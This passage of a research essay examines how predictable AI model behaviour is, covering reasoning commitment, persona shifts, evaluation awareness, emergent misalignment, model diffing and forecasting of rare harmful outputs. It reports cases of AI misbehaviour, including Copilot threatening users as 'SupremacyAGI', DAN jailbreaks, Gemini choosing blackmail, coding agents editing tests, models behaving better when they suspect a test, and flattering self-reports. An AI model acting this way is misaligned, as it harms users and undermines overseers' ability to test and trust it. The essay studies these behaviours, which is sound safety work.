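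The results are better evidence of stable beliefs than of stable preferences, because the researchers told the models how to weigh the two kinds of error in the matched questions. A model that follows those instructions in both medicine and Werewolf shows that it can apply someone else's priorities consistently. It reveals its own priorities only in the one decision per field that came without a threshold, such as whether to screen the patient. A test of stable preferences would present the same trade-off, without instructions, in many unrelated situations and check whether one set of priorities predicted the choices.

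### How reasoning commits a run to a view

A model given the same question twice can also, by chance, reason its way to a different view each time and then stick to that view for the rest of the run.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per field, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning, without asking for a number. They then had it continue each piece five times, asking for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and field. If the written reasoning didn't matter, answers that followed the same piece would differ as much as answers that followed different pieces.

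The intraclass correlation shows how much the reasoning matters:

intraclass correlation = variance between pieces of reasoning ÷ (variance between them + variance within them)

Suppose the variance is 0.03 between pieces of reasoning and 0.01 among answers that share the same reasoning. The correlation is then 0.03 ÷ 0.04 = 0.75, so three quarters of the variation for that case comes from differences in the reasoning the model wrote. Smolin and Wilder found values around 0.5.

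The correlation is a share of the variance, so it doesn't show how far apart the answers were. Two variances of 0.03 give a correlation of 0.5, and so do two variances of 0.0003. In the first case, the average answers after different pieces of reasoning typically lie about 17 percentage points from their overall mean, and in the second, less than 2 points. Only the larger spread would make much difference to most decisions.

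Another experiment tested whether the reasoning also affected decisions. The researchers wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers after one piece of reasoning helped predict answers after another, as expected from two runs with the same weights. But predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same piece of reasoning.

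This changes what people can learn from a rate. If the coding agent edits the test in 30 of 100 runs, its chance of doing so might stay at 30% throughout every run. Or, in 30 runs, it might conclude early in its reasoning that the test is out of date, after which it almost always edits the test. In the other 70, it would conclude that the function is wrong and almost never edit the test. The overall rate is the same, but in the second case someone who reads the early reasoning can predict the edit. The evidence for such commitment comes from two models that reasoned openly about likelihood, and it would be less useful with a model that does not write down the decisive step.

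### Changes of character

A model's behaviour can change greatly when the context leads it to play a different character. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* traces this to pretraining, in which a network learns to imitate the author of whatever text it receives. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about other capitals, because such lists are common in its training data. If the text looks like a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model answers the question, as the assistant would. Later training teaches it to play that assistant all the time, but it can still play other characters.

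In February 2024, a Reddit user falsely told Microsoft's Copilot chatbot that its new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required people to worship it. The user said they disliked both the name and the law, and asked whether they could still call it Copilot. Copilot answered as SupremacyAGI, called itself the user's master, and threatened to torture and kill people who objected. Microsoft patched the problem within days.

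Anyone who knew that the model was playing a tyrannical machine could have guessed that it would make threats. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that much of a model's behaviour follows from the traits of a character. It is harder to predict which texts will bring out which character. The user's question made a false claim about the chatbot's name and status, but did not tell it to play a role.

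The history of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, suggests that nobody had a short rule for how context changes a model's behaviour. In December 2022, users got ChatGPT to provide forbidden content by telling it to play DAN, a character who could "do anything now". OpenAI blocked the prompt, users changed it, and DAN went through at least 13 versions in the following year. Understanding AI reports that developers have mostly stopped casual users from jailbreaking models with personas, partly by collecting huge sets of jailbreaks and training models to resist them, but that experts still regularly get past the safeguards. Such training can work without anyone knowing what the examples have in common, so its success is only weak evidence that the effect of context came to follow a rule.

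A model's character can also shift gradually over a long conversation. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had used ChatGPT for years for everyday things such as recipes. In May 2025 he asked it about pi, and the conversation turned to philosophy. When he suggested that scientists were taking a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, GPT-4o called this "incredibly insightful". Understanding AI cites his case as an example of how long conversations can lead a model into unexpected and potentially harmful behaviour when it is only weakly tied to the assistant character.

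The mechanism is plausible because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. A flattering reply makes another more likely, so a small tendency can build up over hundreds of messages, and single-question tests would miss it. But one case can't show how often this happens. The assistant OpenAI trained might also have been prone to flattery from the start. In that case, the model's character stayed the same, and the long conversation only gave the flattery more opportunity to do harm.

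Activations could help to distinguish these explanations. A persona vector is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. The "assistant axis" is a similar pattern that corresponds to how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant character. If flattery increased while the model's position on the axis stayed the same, the flattery would probably be coming from the assistant character itself. Tracking the axis alone could reveal that the model had left its usual character, but not which character it had adopted.

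### Tests that the model recognises

The contexts that matter most for safety are tests and real use, because developers use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a method for reducing covert misbehaviour. In the experiment, reasoning about being evaluated caused a model to take fewer covert actions.

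This distorts measurements, but in a known direction. Suppose the coding agent edits tests 2% of the time when it thinks that somebody is evaluating it and 20% of the time otherwise, and that it recognises nine out of ten evaluations. The developers will measure

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

while the true rate in real use is 20%, provided the agent never mistakes real work for an evaluation. They would greatly underestimate the problem, but if they knew that recognition always improved behaviour, they could at least treat 3.8% as a minimum.

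In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini didn't reliably behave better when it identified a scenario as artificial. According to Gravity7, the effect depended on the purpose Gemini inferred for the scenario, and it took more unethical actions when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a test of capability. In one case it described the scenario as "a classic puzzle setup" and concluded that the solution was to blackmail someone called Kyle. The rate of unethical actions measured in artificial scenarios could therefore be too high or too low.

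Gemini's behaviour may still follow a simple rule, which is that it behaves worse when it interprets a situation as a puzzle. This rule would explain results that otherwise look contradictory. People can apply it only if they know how the model interprets the situation, and in the blackmail case Gemini wrote its interpretation down. A model that recognises a test without mentioning it could follow an equally simple rule and still look erratic to outside observers.

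Models already seem to recognise some evaluations without saying so. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that the older model was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes silently, and expects future versions always to be aware of them unless the current course changes. This forecast goes beyond the evidence, because a model can show more signs of awareness by mentioning its suspicions more often, without having more of them.

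Test results are distorted when a model suspects an evaluation more or less often during testing than in real use, so more suspicion does not always make tests less informative. If the coding agent also suspected an evaluation in 90% of its real work, its true rate of editing tests would be 3.8%, the same as the developers measured.

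## How behaviour changes from one version to the next

When developers test how often a model behaves in a certain way, the result describes the version they tested, but people often keep using a model's name after the model has changed. "The same model" can mean the same weights, the same base model with new fine-tuning, or just the same product name on a new base model.

### What each kind of change puts in doubt

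If a model's weights stay the same, explanations of its internals still describe the right network. But its behaviour can change, because whoever runs it can change its instructions, its hosting or how long it reasons. For example, DeepSeek R1's reasoning was much less legible on one host than on another. Any rate measured under other conditions is therefore in doubt.

Further fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so previously measured rates of behaviour may no longer hold, even under identical conditions. Internal explanations may not hold either. Barez and colleagues report that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint, a saved version of the network, works less well on another. The same algorithm can also move to different parts of the network, so equal test scores don't show that an old internal explanation still holds. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may also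 need replacing if each training run produces a different way of writing.

A new base model puts almost all earlier findings in doubt, including those about what the model can't do. For example, monitorability fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, which shows how little one model's written reasoning guarantees about the next model. Developers can't assume the old results still hold, but they can run the same tests on the new model.

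Outsiders often don't know which kind of change has happened. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and co-authors tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. Both tests used the same model name, but a provider can point such a name at an updated version without telling anyone.

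### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on insecure code. One model's answer was that AI should enslave humanity. In a control, they used the same code but presented it as serving an educational purpose. This had little effect, so the code alone can't explain the change.

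The rate of bad answers varies a lot between models. Craig Dickson repeated the experiment on nine open models, and Kaplan reports that 0.68% of their answers were misaligned after the insecure-code training and 0.07% without it. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format. Rates this low are hard to compare. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. The original evaluation had eight questions, and repeated answers to them are not independent.

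The topic of the training data also matters. Training on insecure code had relatively little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, but other researchers made a small Qwen 2.5 model misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. So a model that resists one kind of harmful training may still be vulnerable to another.

A model can become misaligned without anyone deliberately training it on harmful examples. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and co-authors, a model that learned to cheat on coding rewards became misaligned on six evaluations, which covered behaviour such as sabotage. After more safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat evaluations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. If a coding agent has learned to edit tests, good results in chat evaluations would therefore be weak evidence about its behaviour on agentic tasks.

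One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training rather than teaching it anything new. Kaplan adopts this view, which fits the finding that even harmless training data can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. But erosion alone doesn't explain why the same insecure code did so little damage when it was written for a class. Another possibility is that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model, such as its ability to play a malicious character. This fits the result better, because writing insecure code for a class doesn't suggest such a character.

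In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the harmful tendency exists before fine-tuning. They compared the activations of models before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice about extreme sports, and found two patterns that affected behaviour. Adding one pattern to the original model's activations made it give harmful answers without any fine-tuning. The other controlled how often the model refused requests. Both explanations could therefore be partly right, since fine-tuning seems to affect a harmful tendency and the model's refusals separately.

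### Drift that depends on whether the model reasons

Published studies often report only whether a model became misaligned, not how much harmful data it took or how much of the difference was noise. To measure both, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful.

Kaplan then tested the models' self-interest by checking whether they turn down resources, access or autonomy that their task doesn't require. The test had 30 questions in six wordings each, and another language model classified the replies. Kaplan calls a change in such tendencies disposition drift. He measures it as the change in the share of aligned answers compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. This separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

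Qwen can either reason before it answers or answer directly, so Kaplan could test the same weights both ways. The first two rows of the table show the drop in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points. The last row shows how far the activations moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful data.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
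|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, reasoning off | 5 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Drift, reasoning on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

Kaplan detected no drift with reasoning on until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but the drift grew steadily with reasoning off. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, drifted by 19 points at 75% harmful data and 31 points at 100%. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because two later experiments in which Kaplan ran the 75% comparison without reasoning gave drifts of 21 and 23 points rather than 30.

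A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. At 75% harmful data, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, even though Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before it finished. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to reduce the drift, from 23 points to 15, but this result was less certain.

The model rarely wrote misaligned reasoning and then gave an aligned answer. At 75% harmful data, this happened in only 6 of 349 replies. At 100%, the opposite was more common, with aligned reasoning before a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 replies. Someone reading only the chain of thought in those 22 cases would have wrongly expected an aligned answer.

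Kaplan suggests two main reasons why reasoning makes such a difference. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mostly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also give the original safety training more chance to influence the answer. Fine-tuning on the same harmful answers with reasoning included would help to distinguish these explanations, because the protection should disappear if the first is correct.

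Kaplan describes the reasoning as hiding a change in disposition. But if a disposition is the rate of a behaviour under given conditions, the same weights have one disposition with reasoning and another without it, and at 75% harmful data only the one without reasoning had clearly changed. On either description, a company could test the model with reasoning on, then turn reasoning off to save money and get behaviour its tests never covered.

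The internal readings changed as the model drifted, but they also changed under harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the subsequent training on harmful answers did, without making the model more self-interested. Readings from two training runs that differed only in their random seed differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. A large reading therefore shows that the network changed, but a comparison with a harmless fine-tune is needed to tell whether the change is bad.

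Even after training on correct advice, Llama refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests and Qwen without reasoning refused 31 points fewer, though Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons in advance. The study covers only two small models and changes that Kaplan induced on purpose, so it is unknown how far reasoning protects larger models.

What a test measures can matter as much as how the model runs. In a preliminary experiment across seven traits, the fully harmful model's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. Seeing that change required measuring self-interest separately.

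### Finding changes with a crosscoder

Model diffing compares two models' internals or outputs to find what changed. Software developers similarly look at the lines that differ between two versions of a program instead of rereading all of it. But a list of changed weights would mean nothing to a reader, so researchers have to express the difference in concepts.

A crosscoder does this by extending the sparse autoencoder to two models. Both models process the same text. For each token, the crosscoder combines their activations, xᴬ and xᴮ, into a single list of strengths f₁, …, fₘ, most of which are zero. Each feature has one pattern for model A and another for model B, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild both sets of activations:

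x̂ᴬ = f₁d₁ᴬ + … + fₘdₘᴬ

x̂ᴮ = f₁d₁ᴮ + … + fₘdₘᴮ

Training minimises the total error, while allowing only a few strengths to be active at a time:

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖²

Because the strengths are the same in both reconstructions, feature 12 in one model corresponds to feature 12 in the other. To judge whether a feature belongs to one model, researchers compare the lengths of its two patterns:

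relative norm for A = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ ÷ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature. If model A is the old coding agent and model B the new one, a feature with length 0.1 in A and 1.9 in B scores 0.05, so it is almost exclusive to the new agent.

This score can make shared features look exclusive. Early crosscoders kept the strengths sparse with a penalty on each feature of

λ × fᵢ × (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

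Suppose both agents represent the concept of a test equally, with patterns of length 1. One shared feature at strength 2 has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) × λ = 4λ. Two features at strength 2, one with a pattern only in A and the other only in B, have a penalty of 2λ each, for the same total, and they rebuild the activations just as well. Training therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, so a concept that never changed can appear as one that the old agent lost and another that the new agent gained. The penalty also shortens patterns, so if B uses a concept only weakly, B's pattern for it can shrink to zero, making the concept look exclusive to A.

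Kassem and colleagues avoid the penalty, citing earlier work on these two faults. Instead, they keep only a limited number of the strongest features. Splitting a concept in two then takes up two of the limited slots rather than one, so training discourages it.

A limited number of places for features creates the opposite problem. Shared features tend to crowd out the single-model features that researchers are looking for, because each shared feature reduces the error for both models at once. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic makes this worse, because the changes are small and contribute little to the total error.

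Kassem and colleagues' solution, the Delta-Crosscoder, divides the features into a shared group and a non-shared group and adds another error to the total:

‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − sum over non-shared features of fᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

The non-shared features now have to account for the difference between the models by themselves. Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models with known changes, such as false beliefs about baking or a preference for cats. They found a feature that controlled or clearly matched the change in each of the ten models, compared with at most six for the older crosscoders they tested. Of the three highest-ranked features for each model, usually only the top one had any effect on behaviour. Even a good ranking therefore includes features that don't affect behaviour, which researchers have to rule out by changing the activations and seeing what the model does.

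### Models with different architectures

New releases often have a different architecture from their predecessors, so a method that can compare a model only with its own fine-tune has limited use. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) extended the technique to unrelated models. A crosscoder can already handle activations of different sizes, because each model has its own patterns. But different models divide text into different tokens, so the researchers first matched stretches of text across the models. They then trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations.

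They also reserved some features for each model by fixing the other model's pattern at zero. Without this change, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89 rather than 1.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off. In another comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. They hadn't set the crosscoder to look for any of these topics.

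Reserving features for one model doesn't prove that the other model lacks them. In a simulation with known concepts, the new design recovered more of the exclusive ones than the standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive. To check features in real models, the researchers trained a separate translation between the two models' activations, used it to add a feature from one model to the other, and had a language model judge whether the effect was the same. Features from the reserved groups were more likely than the standard crosscoder's exclusive features to have no equivalent effect, but an effect could also be missing because the simple translation was inadequate.

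### Simpler ways to compare models

A crosscoder is expensive to train, and sometimes subtraction is enough. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

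They converted this average into likely words and also added it to the new model's activations to see how its text changed. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes, the results were full of cooking terms, even though the web texts were unrelated to baking.

The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and let it ask the models five questions. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activation differences. For more specific details, its success rates were 30% with the activation differences and 1% without them.

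These test models were unusually easy cases, though, because their training data was so uniform that they seem to have learned to keep its topic active all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, GPT-5 no longer reliably identified even the general topic. Broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no readable trace. Companies' updates are usually closer to this broad training, so the 91% result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on them.

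Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' output scores instead. A model gives every possible next token v a score before it converts the scores into probabilities. For each point x in a text, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = score after fine-tuning − score before

Then they list the tokens whose scores rose most, typically the top 100, and count how many lists each token appears on. These counts can reveal words that fine-tuning made more likely but that are still rare, which someone reading only the model's text could miss. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant words this way than with activation differences at every mix of fine-tuning data and ordinary text they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text.

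A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given 52 biases and then trained to conceal them. Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" was among the top words, and one bias was to believe that AI graders prefer recipes with chocolate. Kocher and colleagues could match the words against the list of biases, but an auditor who saw only "chocolate" or "math" would still need to work out what the model did with that topic. The choice of text also mattered, since a bias about colour words in Spanish showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

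Many outsiders can't see a model's activations or full output scores. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that needs only the models' replies. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and had another language model describe how each pair of replies differed. They grouped similar descriptions, summarised each group as a claim such as "model A uses more tables", and tested the claims on 500 new prompts. The method was about as accurate as a more complicated one based on a sparse autoencoder, and its descriptions were usually less tied to individual words and symbols.

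Kempf and colleagues found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with both methods. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in a preview. They also examined a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The claim that this model gave harmful advice identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, so a smaller sample could easily have missed the most important difference.

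### What diffing can establish

Diffing can draw attention to a change that nobody thought to test for, as the copyright feature and the Gemini tables show. A change found this way is fairly well established if researchers can then measure it directly or produce it by altering the activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in a 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release, which is plausible but unproven.

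Comparing two versions of a model can't show that nothing changed beyond the differences it finds. Kempf and colleagues tried both of their methods on a model fine-tuned to assume that its users were women. Neither method revealed the assumption, because it never appeared in the model's replies to their prompts. Access to the internals might have helped, but a crosscoder can also miss changes, because it learns from a limited set of texts, often at a single layer, and doesn't reconstruct the activations perfectly.

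When Kassem and colleagues compared two copies of the same Llama model, the relative norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method correctly found no difference. This test shows that the method doesn't report large changes where there are none, but not how many real changes it misses. The ten models on which the method succeeded all had changes that researchers had put there deliberately.

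People can at least calculate how large an undetected change in a named behaviour might be. With reasoning on, Kaplan's comparison put the 75% model's self-interest within 3 percentage points of the correct-advice model's, not counting possible differences between servers. But that limit applied only to one trait and one setting, and the same weights scored 30 points lower when he switched reasoning off.

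## How well a model's behaviour can be predicted

The most direct way to predict a model's behaviour is to test it and assume that it will carry on in the same way. Suppose the coding agent gets through 3,000 independent trials without once editing a test. Its true rate of editing tests could still be above zero, because a rare behaviour may fail to appear by luck. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no edits in n trials is

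(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no edited tests in 3,000 trials would be about 5%, and it would be smaller for any higher rate. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 edited tests in a million uses. After n clean trials, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

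Like any measured rate, the limit applies only to the version tested and to the mix of situations in the trials. Running 30 prompts 100 times each also gives 3,000 trials, but these mostly show how the agent handles those 30 prompts.

Developers can try to simulate the mix of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used simulated conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. If a forecast of 1 in 10,000 is off by up to a factor of five, the real rate could be anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000. Simulation was also better than a set of challenging prompts at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

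The researchers fixed these forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated their method after GPT-5.4's release. GPT-5 Thinking labelled both the simulated and the real conversations. If it misses some kind of misbehaviour, it will probably miss it in both, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A pass-or-fail trial does not show how likely a model is to comply with a harmful request. Two requests for dangerous instructions might both end in refusal, though the model would comply with one of them once in 100 attempts and with the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, calls this chance the elicitation probability of a query. The study estimates it by running the query many times, or calculates it from the probabilities the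 model gives to the tokens of a particular harmful answer.

Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger number of queries is likely to include worse ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the top end follows a regular curve. Jones and colleagues assume the curve

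−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

and estimate C and k from the ten highest-scoring queries in the test.

For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 queries reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the top 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On this curve it shrinks by a quarter again with every tenfold increase in queries, so the top 1 in 10,000 should reach 10⁻⁴·⁵ and the top 1 in 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400. The developers would have learned from 1,000 queries that wide use will probably include a query far more dangerous than any they tried, even though none of the 1,000 produced a harmful answer.

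Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests to Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all settings was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

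They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many different standing instructions from a developer. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast for questions where none of the instructions in the test made the misaligned choice the more likely one, and on those questions the error was 14 points.

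Rare failures also become likely over enough queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query looked dangerous, and their method can also forecast that risk.

The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they don't. Even when they do, discontinuity is a problem. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 activates a different thought pattern in the model. A test of 1,000 queries will probably include no such conversation, so its ten highest scores will all come from the ordinary pattern, and the curve fitted to them won't apply to the different pattern. The forecasts are good evidence that rare failures often grow out of common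 near-misses, but some failures may have no near-misses to extrapolate from.

### Asking the model what it would do

Long tasks with tools are expensive to set up and score, so it would help if models could describe how they tend to behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether they can, using nine evaluations and nine models from six laboratories. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

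Each evaluation measures how often the model shows some behaviour under different conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. Blandfort and Pawar predicted these rates in several ways and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they are unrelated. Predicting the same rate for every condition also scores 0.

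| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, given the same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
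| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The model's behaviour in generated lookalike scenarios | 0.14 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information led to better predictions, but asking the model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants, but little information about how they themselves differ from that theory.

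The one difference in the models' answers about themselves was that they were more flattering. From a description alone, the models put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. PropensityBench, one of the nine evaluations, puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. Every model that Blandfort and Pawar asked said it would never do so, and these predictions were on average 42 points too low.

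The results rule out, at least for these models, getting a good predictive summary by asking the model for one. The larger models were not detectably better at giving one. A model could still follow a simple rule without being able to state it, just as a person can speak grammatically without knowing the grammar, so this failure doesn't show that the models behave erratically.

Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's stated probability was a good guide to its decisions, but that probability concerned a single case, such as one patient. Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies over many situations, so their results do not necessarily conflict with that finding. They suggest that a network computes its response to one prompt as it processes the prompt, which makes the information available to report, whereas a tendency may not be represented in any single forward pass.

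Their training experiments fit this explanation. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to predict properties of its own next reply raised its accuracy from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Training models on records of how often they behaved in certain ways made them better at predicting those tendencies. It also changed the tendencies, so the models' predictions partly described how they behaved before the training.

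### Predicting one model from others

The best predictions in the table came from a method that used only other models' behaviour. If other models tend to abandon correct answers more often in law than in physics, the model being predicted probably does too. This is evidence against the idea that behaviour changes between contexts without any pattern, because an accident of one model's training wouldn't recur in models from other companies.

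Some of the variation is peculiar to each model, however, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much:

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The ceiling c is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach. It is below 1 because researchers measure each rate from a limited number of runs, which adds noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share of the non-noise variation that is specific to the model is 1 − (0.6 ÷ 0.9)², or about 0.56.

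The share was about 0.04 for scores on a knowledge exam, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. It was about 0.10 for reward hacking, which in this study meant picking an answer the model believed to be wrong because it earned more points. It was about 0.97 in an evaluation where the model acts as an airline's customer service agent and a user keeps pressing for something the airline's policy forbids. In that evaluation, the average of the other models did not predict the model's behaviour (correlation −0.09).

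The share of 0.97 is calculated from the correlation of −0.09, so the two figures are one finding. It comes from only seven conditions per model, and the correlation was 0.32 in the part of the data that Blandfort and Pawar used for development. But even a correlation of 0.32 would give a share of 0.87 with a ceiling of 0.9. The exact figure is unreliable, but models do seem to differ a lot in which requests lead them to break the policy.

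If so, replacing one model with another could change which situations are risky even if the overall rate of violations stayed the same. A company then couldn't rely on the old model's record to decide where the new one needs supervision. But Blandfort and Pawar mostly compared models from different companies, and successive versions from one company may resemble each other more.

A large model-specific share doesn't make a model unpredictable. The calculation leaves out noise, so the remaining variation should show up again if somebody repeated the same tests on the same model.

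### Lookalike scenarios

Testing a model on similar situations predicted its behaviour poorly, even though repeating the same test works. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write 25 new scenarios from the description of each condition, ran the model on each scenario twice, and used the resulting rate as the prediction. This was their most expensive method, and its average correlation was only 0.14. Letting GPT-5.5 see the original test questions while it wrote the scenarios didn't help, as the correlation was then 0.11.

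The lookalikes did best on a set of scenarios in which an agent can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die to protect its goals. Scenarios written from a bare description predicted the models' behaviour there with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.30 for predictions from the average of other models. When GPT-5.5 had the original prompts to copy from, the correlation fell to 0.27. The copies reproduced the format of an inbox full of emails but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. Models acted acceptably in almost all the copies of the lethal scenario, while their rates of misbehaviour in the original went as high as 85%.

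This is the study's most direct evidence of discontinuity. Two situations that look alike to a reader, and to the model that wrote one of them, can produce very different behaviour. A simple rule might still have predicted both results, because the important feature may have been the pressure, which the bare descriptions preserved and the detailed copies lost. Surface similarity was a poor guide to whether a test result would carry over, so anyone designing tests for a coding agent would need to know which features of the real work affect its choices.

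All of these correlations come from only 7 to 33 conditions per model and evaluation, and from public tests, which the models may have recognised as tests. The agentic evaluations were also harder to predict, because even a model given the exact questions saw only how a task began. Three of the 13 outcomes that Blandfort and Pawar had specified in advance did not appear as expected, including the benefit of showing the original questions to the scenario writer.

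Correlation is also undefined when behaviour doesn't vary, so it can't measure how well a forecast predicts uniformly good behaviour. In nine combinations of model and evaluation, the model did not misbehave in any condition. A forecast of 0% would have been exactly right, but Blandfort and Pawar left these cases out because they had no defined correlation. The best-behaved models are therefore somewhat more predictable than the averages suggest, at least in the tested situations.

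### When stated values predict behaviour

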